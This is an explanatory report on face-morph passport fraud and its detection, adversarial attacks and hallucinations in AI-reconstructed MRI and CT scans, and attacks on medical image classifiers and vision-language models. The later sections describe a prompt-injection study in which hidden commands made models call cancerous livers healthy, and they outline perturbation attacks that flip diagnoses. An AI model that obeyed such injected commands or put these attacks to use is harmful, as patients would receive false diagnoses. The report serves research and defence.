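People can recognise someone they know in very different photographs, but they often make mistakes when they match a stranger to a picture. Kramer and colleagues cite evidence that trained passport officers do this about as well as untrained students. A blend of two celebrities is easy to spot because the viewer knows both faces, but a border officer usually knows neither of the people blended in a passport photograph.

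### How often people accept a morph

*Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017) tested whether people accept passport photographs that blend two faces. In the first experiment, as Godage and colleagues describe it, 28 people judged whether the faces matched in 49 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was in a frame like a UK passport. Seven pairs showed the same person, seven showed different people and 35 included a morph. The participants did not know about the morphs, and they accepted 68% of those that blended the two faces equally.

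Another 42 people then did a similar test after learning about morphing and getting tips on how to spot it, and they could also answer "morph". Godage and colleagues report that errors fell from 32% to 21%. The 68% figure covers only 50/50 blends, so it is not directly comparable. Part of the improvement may have come from the extra answer, since the first group could reject a morph only by calling it a different person. At a workshop in May 2026, Robertson also put the gain from such instruction at about 10 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

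The tips probably helped because Robertson's morphs had visible flaws. When Kramer and colleagues used higher-quality morphs, a training session made no discernible difference, according to Godage and colleagues. The two groups compared had overall accuracy of 52% and 56%, barely better than guessing.

Godage's own study was much larger and tested 469 specialists from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport and visa staff, document examiners and face comparison experts. They judged 400 pairs of photographs, and 410 of the specialists also judged 180 single photographs. A group of 103 students judged only the pairs. The morphs were even blends of people who resembled each other, and many had been carefully retouched to remove flaws.

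| Occupation | People who judged pairs | Correct on pairs | Correct on single photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison expert | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiner, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiner, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guard | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa or ID case handler | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID expert | 53 | 63.1% | 57.2% |
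| Document examiner, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Student | 103 | 56.9% | not tested |

The border guards' figures are identical to those for a miscellaneous group omitted from the table, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. Individual specialists' results on pairs ranged from 20% to 99.5%.

These scores are hard to interpret because most of the pictures were morphs. The paper lists 384 pairs with a morph and only 16 without one, so a participant who answered "morphed" every time would have scored 96%. The single photographs measure false alarms better, since 60 of the 180 were genuine. The published error rates imply that the specialists caught about 65% of the morphs and rejected about 53% of the genuine photographs, which gives a J of 0.12, where guessing would score 0. When the researchers had printed and scanned the photographs, as happens when an applicant submits a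 paper picture, the specialists caught 68% of the morphs and rejected 60% of the genuine ones.

A passport office could not work with so many false alarms. In practice, officers would expect very few morphs and would probably accept most pictures, raising fewer false alarms but missing more morphs. Commenting on the study at a NIST (2022) conference, an audience member similarly suggested that people would probably do worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the images were morphs.

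### Whether training and experience help

Years of training in face comparison made little difference in Godage's study. Specialists with none scored 62.8% on pairs, and those with more than five years scored 62.5%. On single photographs the groups differed (p = 0.018), but people with six to 12 months of training did best and those with more than five years did worst. Training in document examination showed no clear benefit either. According to the paper's summary, trained people made significantly fewer errors, but the paper's tests do not support this.

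Occupation mattered more. Face comparison experts scored significantly higher on pairs than the other specialists, and 12 of the 44 were right more than 90% of the time. They may have been better at detecting morphs or more willing to answer "morphed", which was nearly always correct.

Godage and colleagues also found that scores rose with practice, from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the last. They take this as a reason to train people with many examples. But participants saw their score after each hundred pairs, and anyone who worked out that almost every pair contained a morph could improve just by reporting a morph more often. Scores on single photographs showed no similar improvement.

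There is some evidence that experience with morphs themselves helps people detect them. Godage and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which 14 people who knew morphing very well, including border control specialists, judged 75 morphs and 15 genuine photographs. They were 97% accurate, compared with 79% for 42 inexperienced viewers. The experienced group was small, and some of the morphs were made with GANs, which the inexperienced viewers found easier to detect than conventional blends.

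Robertson argues instead for selecting people with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces, known as super-recognisers, to make the first checks. Godage's participants included 23 super-recognisers, but the researchers left those results for a later study.

### What detection software can do

NIST tests two kinds of detector. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of blending, such as odd texture around the eyes or nostrils. A differential detector also receives a trusted photograph, such as one taken at a border gate, and checks whether the two faces differ in ways that suggest a second person. When someone first applies for a passport, the office often has only the submitted photograph.

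Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. By November 2022, at the same false-alarm rate, the best differential detector missed 36% of a set of high-quality morphs, while every single-image detector still missed at least 95%.

In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of morphs across different methods. In May 2026, NIST's Mei Ngan said that a leading differential detector caught about 72% of morphs, also at a 1%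 false-alarm rate.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. Suppose 100 of the million people passing through a gate carry a morphed passport. A detector with these error rates would catch 72 of them and flag about 10,000 honest travellers, or roughly 139 for every morph it found. Ngan suggested that agencies could first run detectors "behind the scenes" and then investigate the flagged cases.

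*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance on using detectors, advises agencies to choose the threshold according to their risk and staffing. A passport office might set the threshold so that its reviewers can handle each day's false alarms. A border agency might skip the check at its gates for passports from countries that photograph applicants under supervision.

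The guidance treats a flag as the start of an investigation. Its recommended checks depend on where the flag occurs:

- At a passport office, staff inspect the picture and its file data for signs of editing and compare it with the applicant's earlier photographs. If they still have doubts, they reject the picture, keep it as evidence and ask for a new one taken under trusted conditions.
- At a border, officers send the traveller to a second inspection and take a better live photograph. They compare moles, scars and ears, then run the software again with the new picture.

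Ngan and Grother also suggest comparing fingerprints or irises where the passport holds them, because officials often collect these in person. For renewals, an agency can search its whole database for the new photograph. A genuine picture should match the applicant's earlier photographs with very high scores, while a morph should match those of one or both contributors with somewhat lower scores. In NIST's 2022 trial, this search looked promising for renewals but not for first applications.

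Ageing complicates all these comparisons because a face can change a great deal during the life of a ten-year passport, so a low score may mean either a morph or an old photograph.

### Documented cases

Unlike tampering with hospital scans, morphing has confirmed criminal cases. The earliest may date from 2013, before the Bologna paper. IDEMIA, a company that sells identity documents and face recognition systems, says in *Facial Morphing* (2019) that German federal police found a British passport with a morphed photograph on a layer covering the original. Someone had altered an existing passport rather than used a morph to obtain a genuine one.

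*Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) recounts how the German activist group Peng! obtained an authentic German passport in 2018 using a photograph that blended a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The group did this as a protest, and the case shows only that one office accepted one such photograph.

The best-documented criminal use comes from Slovenia. Busch cites a September 2021 police report of more than 40 morphing cases in 12 months at Ljubljana airport. The customers were Albanians who travelled on Slovenian passports through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada. Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry later said they had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 each and wanted refugee status in Canada, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). Several passengers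 on one flight had already passed through automated gates when a Polish border guard caught one of them.

Torkar said in written answers at the NIST conference that a crime group had looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled its customers. The police identified both the owners and the users of the passports and confirmed that the photographs were morphs. They also obtained two of the passports and found that the fingerprints in the chips matched the real owner, which helped them prosecute that person. Checking the traveller's fingerprints at the border should therefore have exposed the fraud, even though the face had passed.

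Elsewhere, reported cases are few or unconfirmed. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries by the European research project iMARS. About half had never found a morph, and the rest had found between one and five, mostly through human checks. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince describes applications for Australian travel authorisation that showed the same man's head with different travellers' features in the middle. Australia's Department of Home Affairs suspected morphing but could not confirm it without the original photographs.

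Nobody knows how many morphed passports are in circulation. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work, and a successful morph would leave no record of a problem. The Slovenian cases do show that organised criminals found the method worth paying for on at least one route.

### Taking the photograph under official control

Applicants can submit a morphed passport photograph only if they supply the picture themselves. If an official photographs them in person and sends the file straight to the passport system, they cannot alter it. NIST considers this one of the most effective defences, and Norway and Sweden were already photographing applicants this way by 2022.

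Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks* describes a German law under which either the passport office takes the photograph or a photographer submits it digitally. The rule took effect in 2025 and ended the routine use of paper photographs brought by applicants. It blocks the method the activists used in 2018, as long as the photographer is honest and the connection to the passport office is secure.

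Allowing private photographers saves applicants a journey, but it means trusting more people. A bribed photographer could submit a morph, as could someone who broke into the photographer's account. Ngan and Grother recommend training and vetting photographers and having them send pictures directly to the agency. At an unattended photo booth, an applicant might also hold a screen showing a morph up to the camera. The booth needs software that can tell a live face from a picture of one, as well as cryptographic protection for the file.

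Controlled photography also does not affect passports already in use. A ten-year passport issued with a morph just before the German rule began could remain valid until 2035. German border officers must still accept passports from countries where applicants supply their own pictures, and criminal groups can move to whichever of those countries has the weakest checks. The rule does not stop someone from covering the photograph in an existing passport, as in the 2013 case, or from borrowing a lookalike's unaltered passport.

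## Scanners whose images are reconstructed by AI

When a neural network reconstructs a scan from raw measurements, its mistakes become part of the only picture the radiologist has. Radiologists can't interpret the measurements by eye, so they can't check the scan against them in the way that a border officer can compare a suspicious passport photograph with the traveller's face.

A small adversarial perturbation in a finished image normally fools only software. But if the perturbation enters the raw measurements, the reconstruction network may turn it into a visible false structure in the scan that both the radiologist and any AI program then analyse.

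Most of the research concerns MRI, which makes images from radio signals that the body gives off in a strong magnetic field. The scanner collects these signals at a fixed rate, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer of them. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) note in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* that hospitals often use twofold acceleration, which means collecting half the full set. Researchers hope that neural networks can produce good images from a quarter or even an eighth.

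### How a detail can vanish without contradicting the data

A simple equation describes the scan:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the true image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is the list of measurements. The matrix A describes how the scanner turns x into y, and e is noise. In CT, A adds up the tissue's absorption along each X-ray path. In MRI, it splits the image into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and gives the strength of some of them. The network f takes y and returns an image f(y), which should be close to x.

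A shortened scan has fewer measurements than pixels, so many different images fit the same data. In a knee-scan test in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) recovered 102,400 pixels from 17,178 measurements, or about one measurement for every six pixels. If Ax represents the measurements of an image x, and z is a pattern for which Az = 0, then A(x + z) = Ax, so adding z to the image doesn't change the measurements. The set of all such patterns is the kernel of A.

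Developers train the network on scanner measurements paired with complete images, adjusting it until its average error is small. Where the scanner didn't measure part of the image, the network can only supply what was usual in the training images. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) points out that no later processing can recover a detail the scanner never captured, and that the network fills the gap with information about other people.

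A two-pixel image illustrates the problem. Suppose the scanner measures only the sum of the pixels, y = x₁ + x₂, and the training images all showed even tissue, with both pixels equal. A patient has a small bright lesion with a dark edge, so the true values are 8 and 2. The scanner measures 10, and the network returns 5 and 5. This fits the measurement perfectly, since 5 + 5 is also 10, but the lesion has disappeared. A network trained only on patients with the lesion would make the opposite mistake and return 8 and 2 for someone with even tissue.

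A data-consistency check tests whether the reconstructed image would have produced the recorded measurements y. The mismatch, ‖A f(y) − y‖, should be no larger than the noise. This can catch a network that ignores its data, but in the example the mismatch is zero whether the network is right or wrong. The check also assumes that y is genuine, so it cannot detect that someone altered the measurements before reconstruction.

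Measurements that barely distinguish two images cause a different problem. Suppose the scanner records y = x₁ + 0.99x₂. Uniform tissue now gives 9.95 and the lesion gives 9.98. A network could learn to return the right image in both cases, but its output would have to move by about 4.2 units (the distance between the two images) when the measurement changed by 0.03. This would amplify the change about 140 times, so a little noise could create or erase the lesion. A network less sensitive to noise would return something between the two images and blur the lesion away. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) proves more generally that if a method accurately recovers two images whose difference is close to the kernel, some inputs will lead it to produce false positives and false negatives.

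### The search for a damaging disturbance

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, looked for such failures in six published networks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the study in 2020. They searched for a disturbance r, added to the image before a simulated scan, that would make this quantity as large as possible:

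½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term grows as the reconstruction changes, the second penalizes the size of the disturbance, and λ sets the balance between them. The program started from random noise and followed the gradient to increase the total. The attack is untargeted, since any large change in the output counts as success.

In a second test, the researchers added small but clearly visible details (playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT") and checked whether they survived reconstruction. In a third test, they gave the networks more or fewer measurements than in training.

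| Network and training images | Tiny disturbance | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP, brain MRI | Image badly distorted | Preserved | Not possible with this network |
| Deep MRI, heart MRI | Severe false features | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN, knee MRI | Substantial false features | Partly blurred | No improvement |
| Med 50, medical CT | Severe false features, though more stable than the three above | Not reported | Worse image |
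| Ell 50, CT of drawn ellipses | Not reported | Lost completely | Much worse image |
| DAGAN, brain MRI | Not reported | Heavily blurred | Worse image |

The smallest disturbance produced Deep MRI's most deceptive result. It was invisible in the original picture, but it caused false features in the reconstruction that Antun and colleagues considered hard to dismiss as errors. The largest disturbance damaged the image so badly that a doctor would have rejected it.

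Ell 50's loss of detail is less surprising because it was trained only on ellipses. But Deep MRI preserved letters and symbols that were also absent from its training data, so a network can reproduce a shape without being trained on examples of it.

Some networks probably did worse with extra measurements because they had learned to correct the errors left by one sampling pattern, and a different pattern leaves different errors. Some MRI scanners let the operator choose how much data to collect for each scan, so a hospital might need a separately trained network for every setting.

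Antun and colleagues also gave the same disturbed data to classical methods, which look for a simple image that fits the measurements and do not learn from other patients. The disturbances hardly affected these methods. The researchers concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstructions, but they accepted that the failures might be rare and did not think the failures ruled out its use. They had searched for bad cases, so their results cannot show how often such cases occur.

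### Classical methods have weaknesses too

The comparison was uneven because Antun and colleagues had computed the disturbances to attack the networks, not the classical methods. Genzel and colleagues attacked both. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images with few changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They treated this method's repeated calculations like the layers of a network so that they could compute a gradient for the attack.

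The table gives the average error on 30 real knee images as a percentage of the image's overall size (its L2 norm). The disturbance is given as a percentage of the measurements' size, and the researchers computed a separate disturbance for each method.

| Method | No disturbance | 1% disturbance | 2.5% disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39% | 10.34% | 12.96% |
| UNet, a simple network | 8.18% | 8.67% | 9.84% |
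| ItNet, a network with data-consistency steps | 7.08% | 7.67% | 9.20% |

ItNet alternates between a network that cleans up the image and a step that moves the result closer to the measurements. It had the smallest error both before and after the attack.

Genzel and colleagues think that training without noise may explain some of the earlier failures. In one of their tests, on handwritten digits, the error of a network trained on noiseless data rose sharply when the worst-case disturbance reached about 15%. A network of the same design trained with random noise was much more robust. The lack of noise cannot be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP failed badly even though Antun's team reports that its training data included noise.

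Average error is also a poor guide to diagnosis, as Genzel and colleagues acknowledge, because a missing tear a few pixels wide would hardly change it. The two kinds of method also failed differently under attack. Total variation smeared fine detail until the knee looked like an oil painting, while the networks' images stayed sharp but gained tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the joint. A radiologist would be more likely to distrust the smeared image, even if the sharp one had a smaller error.

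Darestani and colleagues attacked two trained networks, one untrained network and a classical method on ten knee images. All four were vulnerable to disturbances computed specifically for them. A disturbance aimed at the classical method damaged its results considerably but affected a trained network only mildly, and vice versa. This poor transfer between methods explains why the classical methods Antun tested had seemed immune. Darestani and colleagues do not rank the methods by vulnerability, because nobody can be sure that the search found the worst disturbance for each one.

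They also measured how accurately each method reproduced real abnormalities in 22 knee images. The more advanced of the trained networks did best and the classical method did worst, which is good evidence against returning to classical reconstruction for every shortened scan. But accuracy was again measured by pixel error, and no radiologist judged whether the abnormalities were still recognisable. In one example from the 2019 fastMRI challenge, a public MRI reconstruction competition, every network shown missed a small tear in a knee's meniscus, an injury that may need surgery.

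### False structures in the fastMRI challenge

The next year's competition provided evidence from radiologists about networks that nobody was attacking. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers removed three-quarters or seven-eighths of the data from complete brain scans and asked teams to reconstruct the images. A third part of the contest used scans from manufacturers whose machines had not supplied any training data.

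Six radiologists with nine to 16 years of experience compared the three best entries in each part with the complete scans. They examined six cases per part, and they noticed several false structures:

- One network drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal.
- Another added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with fluid, and blurred the edge of a tumour.
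- A third created a false groove in the brain's surface, or possibly a false vessel.

Some networks also made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. Though unintended, this could harm a patient as much as CT-GAN's removal of a nodule.

The images with false structures still got high scores on the competition's automatic measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images, and identical images score 1. When the organisers removed seven-eighths of the data instead of three-quarters, the finalists' average scores fell by less than 0.02, from about 0.96 to between 0.94 and 0.95. Yet several radiologists said that none of the images made from the smaller amount of data would be acceptable. SSIM was still useful for ranking the teams, since the entry with the highest score also got the radiologists' best rating in 16 of 18 cases.

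Muckley and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't report how often they occur. A later review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), says that many of the top-performing models produced them, but 18 selected cases could not show how common they would be in a hospital. The radiologists could also compare each image with the complete scan, which a doctor reading a shortened scan could not do. The risk probably grows as scans get faster. According to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025), collecting less data makes it more likely that tissue features will disappear or leak into places where they don't belong.

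### Choosing the false detail

A more recent attack tries to make the network draw a particular false detail. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, first reconstructed each scan normally and drew a short white line in the middle of the result. They then searched for a change d to the raw measurements that would minimise the sum of two averages:

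- inside the region with the line, the squared difference between f(y + d) and the picture with the line drawn in
- everywhere else, the squared difference between f(y + d) and the normal reconstruction f(y)

The attack could change each measurement by at most a tiny fixed amount (an L-infinity budget). Unlike some earlier attacks, it does not need a complete scan of the patient, which an attacker would rarely have.

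The team tested two networks on knee and brain scans from the fastMRI collection. To check that the change was hard to see, they made simple images from the original and altered measurements without using a network. The two versions had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of about 1.00. After the networks reconstructed the images, the average similarity between the normal and attacked versions ranged from 0.98 down to 0.68, depending on the network and the type of scan.

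The lowest figure suggests that the attack was powerful but imprecise. A short line alone would change only a small part of the picture, but Buğday and colleagues report that the distortion often spread well beyond it, changing the shape of the knee joint or adding what looked like extra grooves in the brain. They judged these distortions plausible enough to mislead an expert, but no radiologist tested that. Inserting a convincing tear or tumour would be harder, and they suggest it for future work.

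They also tried to detect the attack by reconstructing the same measurements with total variation and comparing the two results. Three standard scores, including SSIM, were almost the same for clean and attacked scans. The ordinary differences between the two methods apparently hid the effect of the false detail. A radiologist comparing the two images might still notice a structure that appeared in only one, but the team did not test this.

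Newer reconstruction methods use diffusion models, which repeatedly adjust the image to fit the measurements as they remove noise. The model fills gaps in the measurements with realistic anatomy, so an error may look better than the blur of an older method. *HalluGen* (2025) used this ability to create test images. For each of 1,450 brain MRI slices, its diffusion model produced a normal reconstruction and two versions with different types of false detail in one to three small patches. Because the researchers chose where to put the errors, other teams can use the images to test detection software. The experiment shows that a diffusion model can produce controlled false detail during reconstruction, but not how often one would do so by accident.

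### Tests from researchers at the FDA

Antun and colleagues hoped that agencies such as the FDA would use their stability test. Researchers at the FDA have since studied the problem, although their papers are not agency policy. Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. A false loop of bowel therefore counts, but the streaks that metal causes in a CT scan do not, because radiologists recognise them. They warn that a network could harm more patients than an older method even if it made fewer serious errors, because doctors would catch fewer of its errors.

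Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, argue that the usual tests are badly suited to finding such errors. Whole-image scores can miss small changes. Tests on plastic objects with simple shapes reveal little about how a network will reconstruct a patient's anatomy. Reader studies measure performance on a chosen task, such as finding a faint lesion, so they may miss a false structure that nobody thought to look for.

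Their own test cuts the network's image and a trusted reference image into small patches. It compares each pair of patches at increasingly fine levels of detail, using the Fourier ring correlation:

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ describe the wave patterns in the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers the patterns at one level of detail, q. A value of 1 means the patches match perfectly at that level. Noise always worsens the match at very fine detail, but if the match drops at too coarse a level, the program flags the patch as a possible hallucination. Working in patches prevents a correct background from hiding a local error.

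The researchers tried this test on a GAN that sharpens CT images after they have been shrunk fourfold. In one image, the GAN had split a single loop of bowel in two and added something that looked like plaque. It was trained on smooth-looking CT images of six patients. On 188 images of another patient, the test flagged 3.7% of patches when the images were similarly smooth, and 6.5% when the scanner's software had made them sharper. Changing an ordinary scanner setting therefore increased the apparent error rate by about three-quarters.

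These percentages depend on the threshold, which the researchers tuned on five images from the same patient. The flagged patches are only candidates for an expert to check. The greater limitation is that the test needs a trusted reference, such as a complete scan. A manufacturer or regulator can obtain one when testing a product, but a radiologist reading a shortened scan has nothing to compare it with.

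### Accidental errors and deliberate attacks

There is much stronger evidence that AI reconstruction adds false detail by accident than that attackers cause it deliberately. False detail appeared in the fastMRI challenge without any interference, and Granstedt and colleagues write that clinical samples have recently confirmed the concern. The deliberate attacks have all taken place on researchers' computers.

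Attacks also make ordinary noise look more dangerous than it is. Buğday and colleagues suggest that noise alone could easily produce similar errors, but they tested only disturbances designed to cause harm. Genzel's team compared such disturbances with random noise on simulated MRI scans of ellipses. When the disturbance was 8% of the size of the measurements, ItNet's average error was 19.0% for the worst disturbance they could find and 2.5% for random noise. For total variation, the figures were 20.7% and 5.5%. Random noise is therefore a less likely cause of accidental errors than missing data, unfamiliar scanners and unusual features such as surgical staples.

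To carry out Buğday's attack in a hospital, someone would need a copy of the scanner's network and would have to change the raw data before reconstruction. Darestani and colleagues call an MRI scanner "a closed system" with no explicit adversary, and Genzel and colleagues also say that medical imaging typically has none. Both teams study worst-case disturbances mainly to learn how badly a method could fail. Their description is a little too reassuring, because in a risk survey Mahler and colleagues identified the computer that controls a CT scanner as its most vulnerable part. An insider or intruder who controlled such a computer might be able to reach the raw data.

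But an intruder with that much access would have easier options. They could edit the finished image with a tool like CT-GAN, which needs no knowledge of the reconstruction network. If they wanted the raw data to match the fake image, they could add the signal of a simulated lesion to it, as researchers have done openly in PET scanning. Such a lesion should appear whichever method reconstructs the image, whereas a disturbance designed for one network may have little effect on another method. The adversarial attack's main advantage is that it changes the measurements very little, but this is a small advantage because hardly anyone looks at them.

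A radiologist could not tell from one image whether a false structure came from an accident or an attack. A slower scan with complete data, preferably on another machine, could show whether the structure was real. If the hospital had kept the raw measurements, the radiologist could also compare the image with a classical reconstruction of them. If the structure was false but a digital signature showed that nobody had changed the measurements since the scan, the hospital would have reason to suspect the reconstruction software and check other patients' scans.

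## False AI advice beside a true image

An attacker can also change what the AI reports about an image without visibly changing the image. CT-GAN's edits fooled both radiologists and software, but this attack harms the patient only if the attacker makes the model give a wrong answer and the radiologist trusts that answer over the image. Researchers have studied these two steps, but in separate experiments.

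### Corrupting a chest X-ray model

In August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* tested the first step with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers gave it a real X-ray and a short description containing one made-up word. The generator used the description to make a close copy of the X-ray, and a disease classifier scored the copy. The researchers then used the classifier's gradient to adjust the numbers that represent the description until the classifier gave a wrong answer.

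The table gives the AUC of three classifiers, first for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and then for a set of chest diseases. The middle column shows the AUC under the most damaging of three older attacks, all of which change pixels directly.

| Task and classifier | Original X-rays | Strongest older attack | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
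| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Several diseases, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Several diseases, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Several diseases, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

An AUC below 0.5 means X-rays with the disease tended to get lower scores than X-rays without it. In some examples the classifier reported no disease on an abnormal X-ray, and in others it reported an enlarged heart or fluid on a normal one.

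The clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered X-rays in the atelectasis test but for only 73.8% in the test with several diseases. In the other 26.2%, the attack had apparently changed the visible evidence as well, so those images were closer to content edits. The researchers call this an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it.

The defences tested recovered little of the lost performance. The attack lowered EfficientNet's AUC for several diseases from 0.80 to 0.44. Blurring the image and JPEG compression each raised it to 0.46. These methods remove fine-grained changes, whereas a diffusion model can make broader ones. The best defence, adversarial training with a large share of attacked images, raised the AUC to 0.54, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

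The attack needs a copy of the classifier to compute the gradient, and the researchers did not test whether the altered X-rays also fool other models. The classifiers were mediocre at finding atelectasis even on unaltered X-rays, so a good commercial product might be harder to fool.

### Hidden instructions and altered backgrounds

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. It also follows instructions, so an attacker can hide a command in its input, which is called prompt injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024), using liver images from nine patients with clearly visible cancer. They told the models to describe the liver as healthy, placing the command in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in an earlier image.

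A hidden command raised the share of tests in which GPT-4o missed the cancer from 19% to 89%. The miss rate rose from 22% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 26% to 61% for Reka Core and from 52% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus. Text so faint or small that a person could easily overlook it worked about as well as clear text. Some replies revealed the attack by mentioning that the model had ignored abnormalities as instructed, and the researchers did not count those as successes.

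An attacker can do this without knowing how the model works internally. The results come from only nine patients and four 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how often current models would follow such a command.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, instead computed perturbations on four openly available image models and tested whether they transferred to six vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered only patches of background, leaving the diseased area untouched, and changed pixel values by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The calculation also shifted the models' attention (the weight they give to each part of an image) from the disease to the altered patches. In one example, a model that had described a possible brain tumour in the original image described the altered image as a normal scan.

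A language model graded, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved towards a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The attack's average grade was 0.79 on the open model InternVL and between 0.46 and 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of 0.79 does not mean that 79% of the diagnoses were wrong. Ghosh and colleagues write that their method nearly doubled the best earlier score on GPT-5, from 0.225 to 0.408, but their results table lists an earlier attack at 0.330.

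There is little evidence for their conclusion that the changes are subtle enough to deceive human experts. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated the image quality at 3.5, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two earlier attacks, but no radiologist tried to pick out the altered images.

### Lesions that models report after erasure

A model's answer can also fail to match the image without any attack. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to erase a known lesion from each of 219 images, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays and brain scans, and fill the gap to match its surroundings. As a control, the same software filled an equal area elsewhere in the image and left the lesion in place.

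Nine commercial models, among them Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased images. They were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images that did contain the lesion, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, every model asked for a better one, so the question alone did not prompt the false reports.

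To measure how much an answer depended on the lesion, the researchers used this difference:

evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images where the model did not confirm the lesion − the same share for control images

Declining to decide counted as not confirming, but asking for a better image did not. A model that always followed the visible lesion would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

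A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erasures and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged successful, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The clinicians' readings are interim, but they make it unlikely that leftover traces of the lesions explain all of the models' false reports. The models may be inferring disease from the surrounding tissue or from an instrument in the picture.

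Training can reduce the problem on edited images. A small model the team trained on erased and control images reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. On unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model it was built from. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did better on unedited pairs from a new hospital.

If an attacker removed a real tumour from a scan, a model with this fault might still report the tumour and be right about the patient by luck. A radiologist would have little reason to believe the report, because the same models reported findings on 9% to 31% of unedited images without a lesion.

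### How far experts follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence on the second step. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

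| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger.

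The radiologists had AI suggestions for every mammogram, so the table compares good advice with bad advice. The drop therefore doesn't measure the harm done by wrong advice alone, since good advice may have raised the figures in the first column. The two columns also cover different mammograms, some of which may have been harder. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated and that its results do not carry over directly to practice.

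*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) filled several of these gaps by testing a real product. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity, the share of healthy cases they cleared, rose from 21% to 39%.

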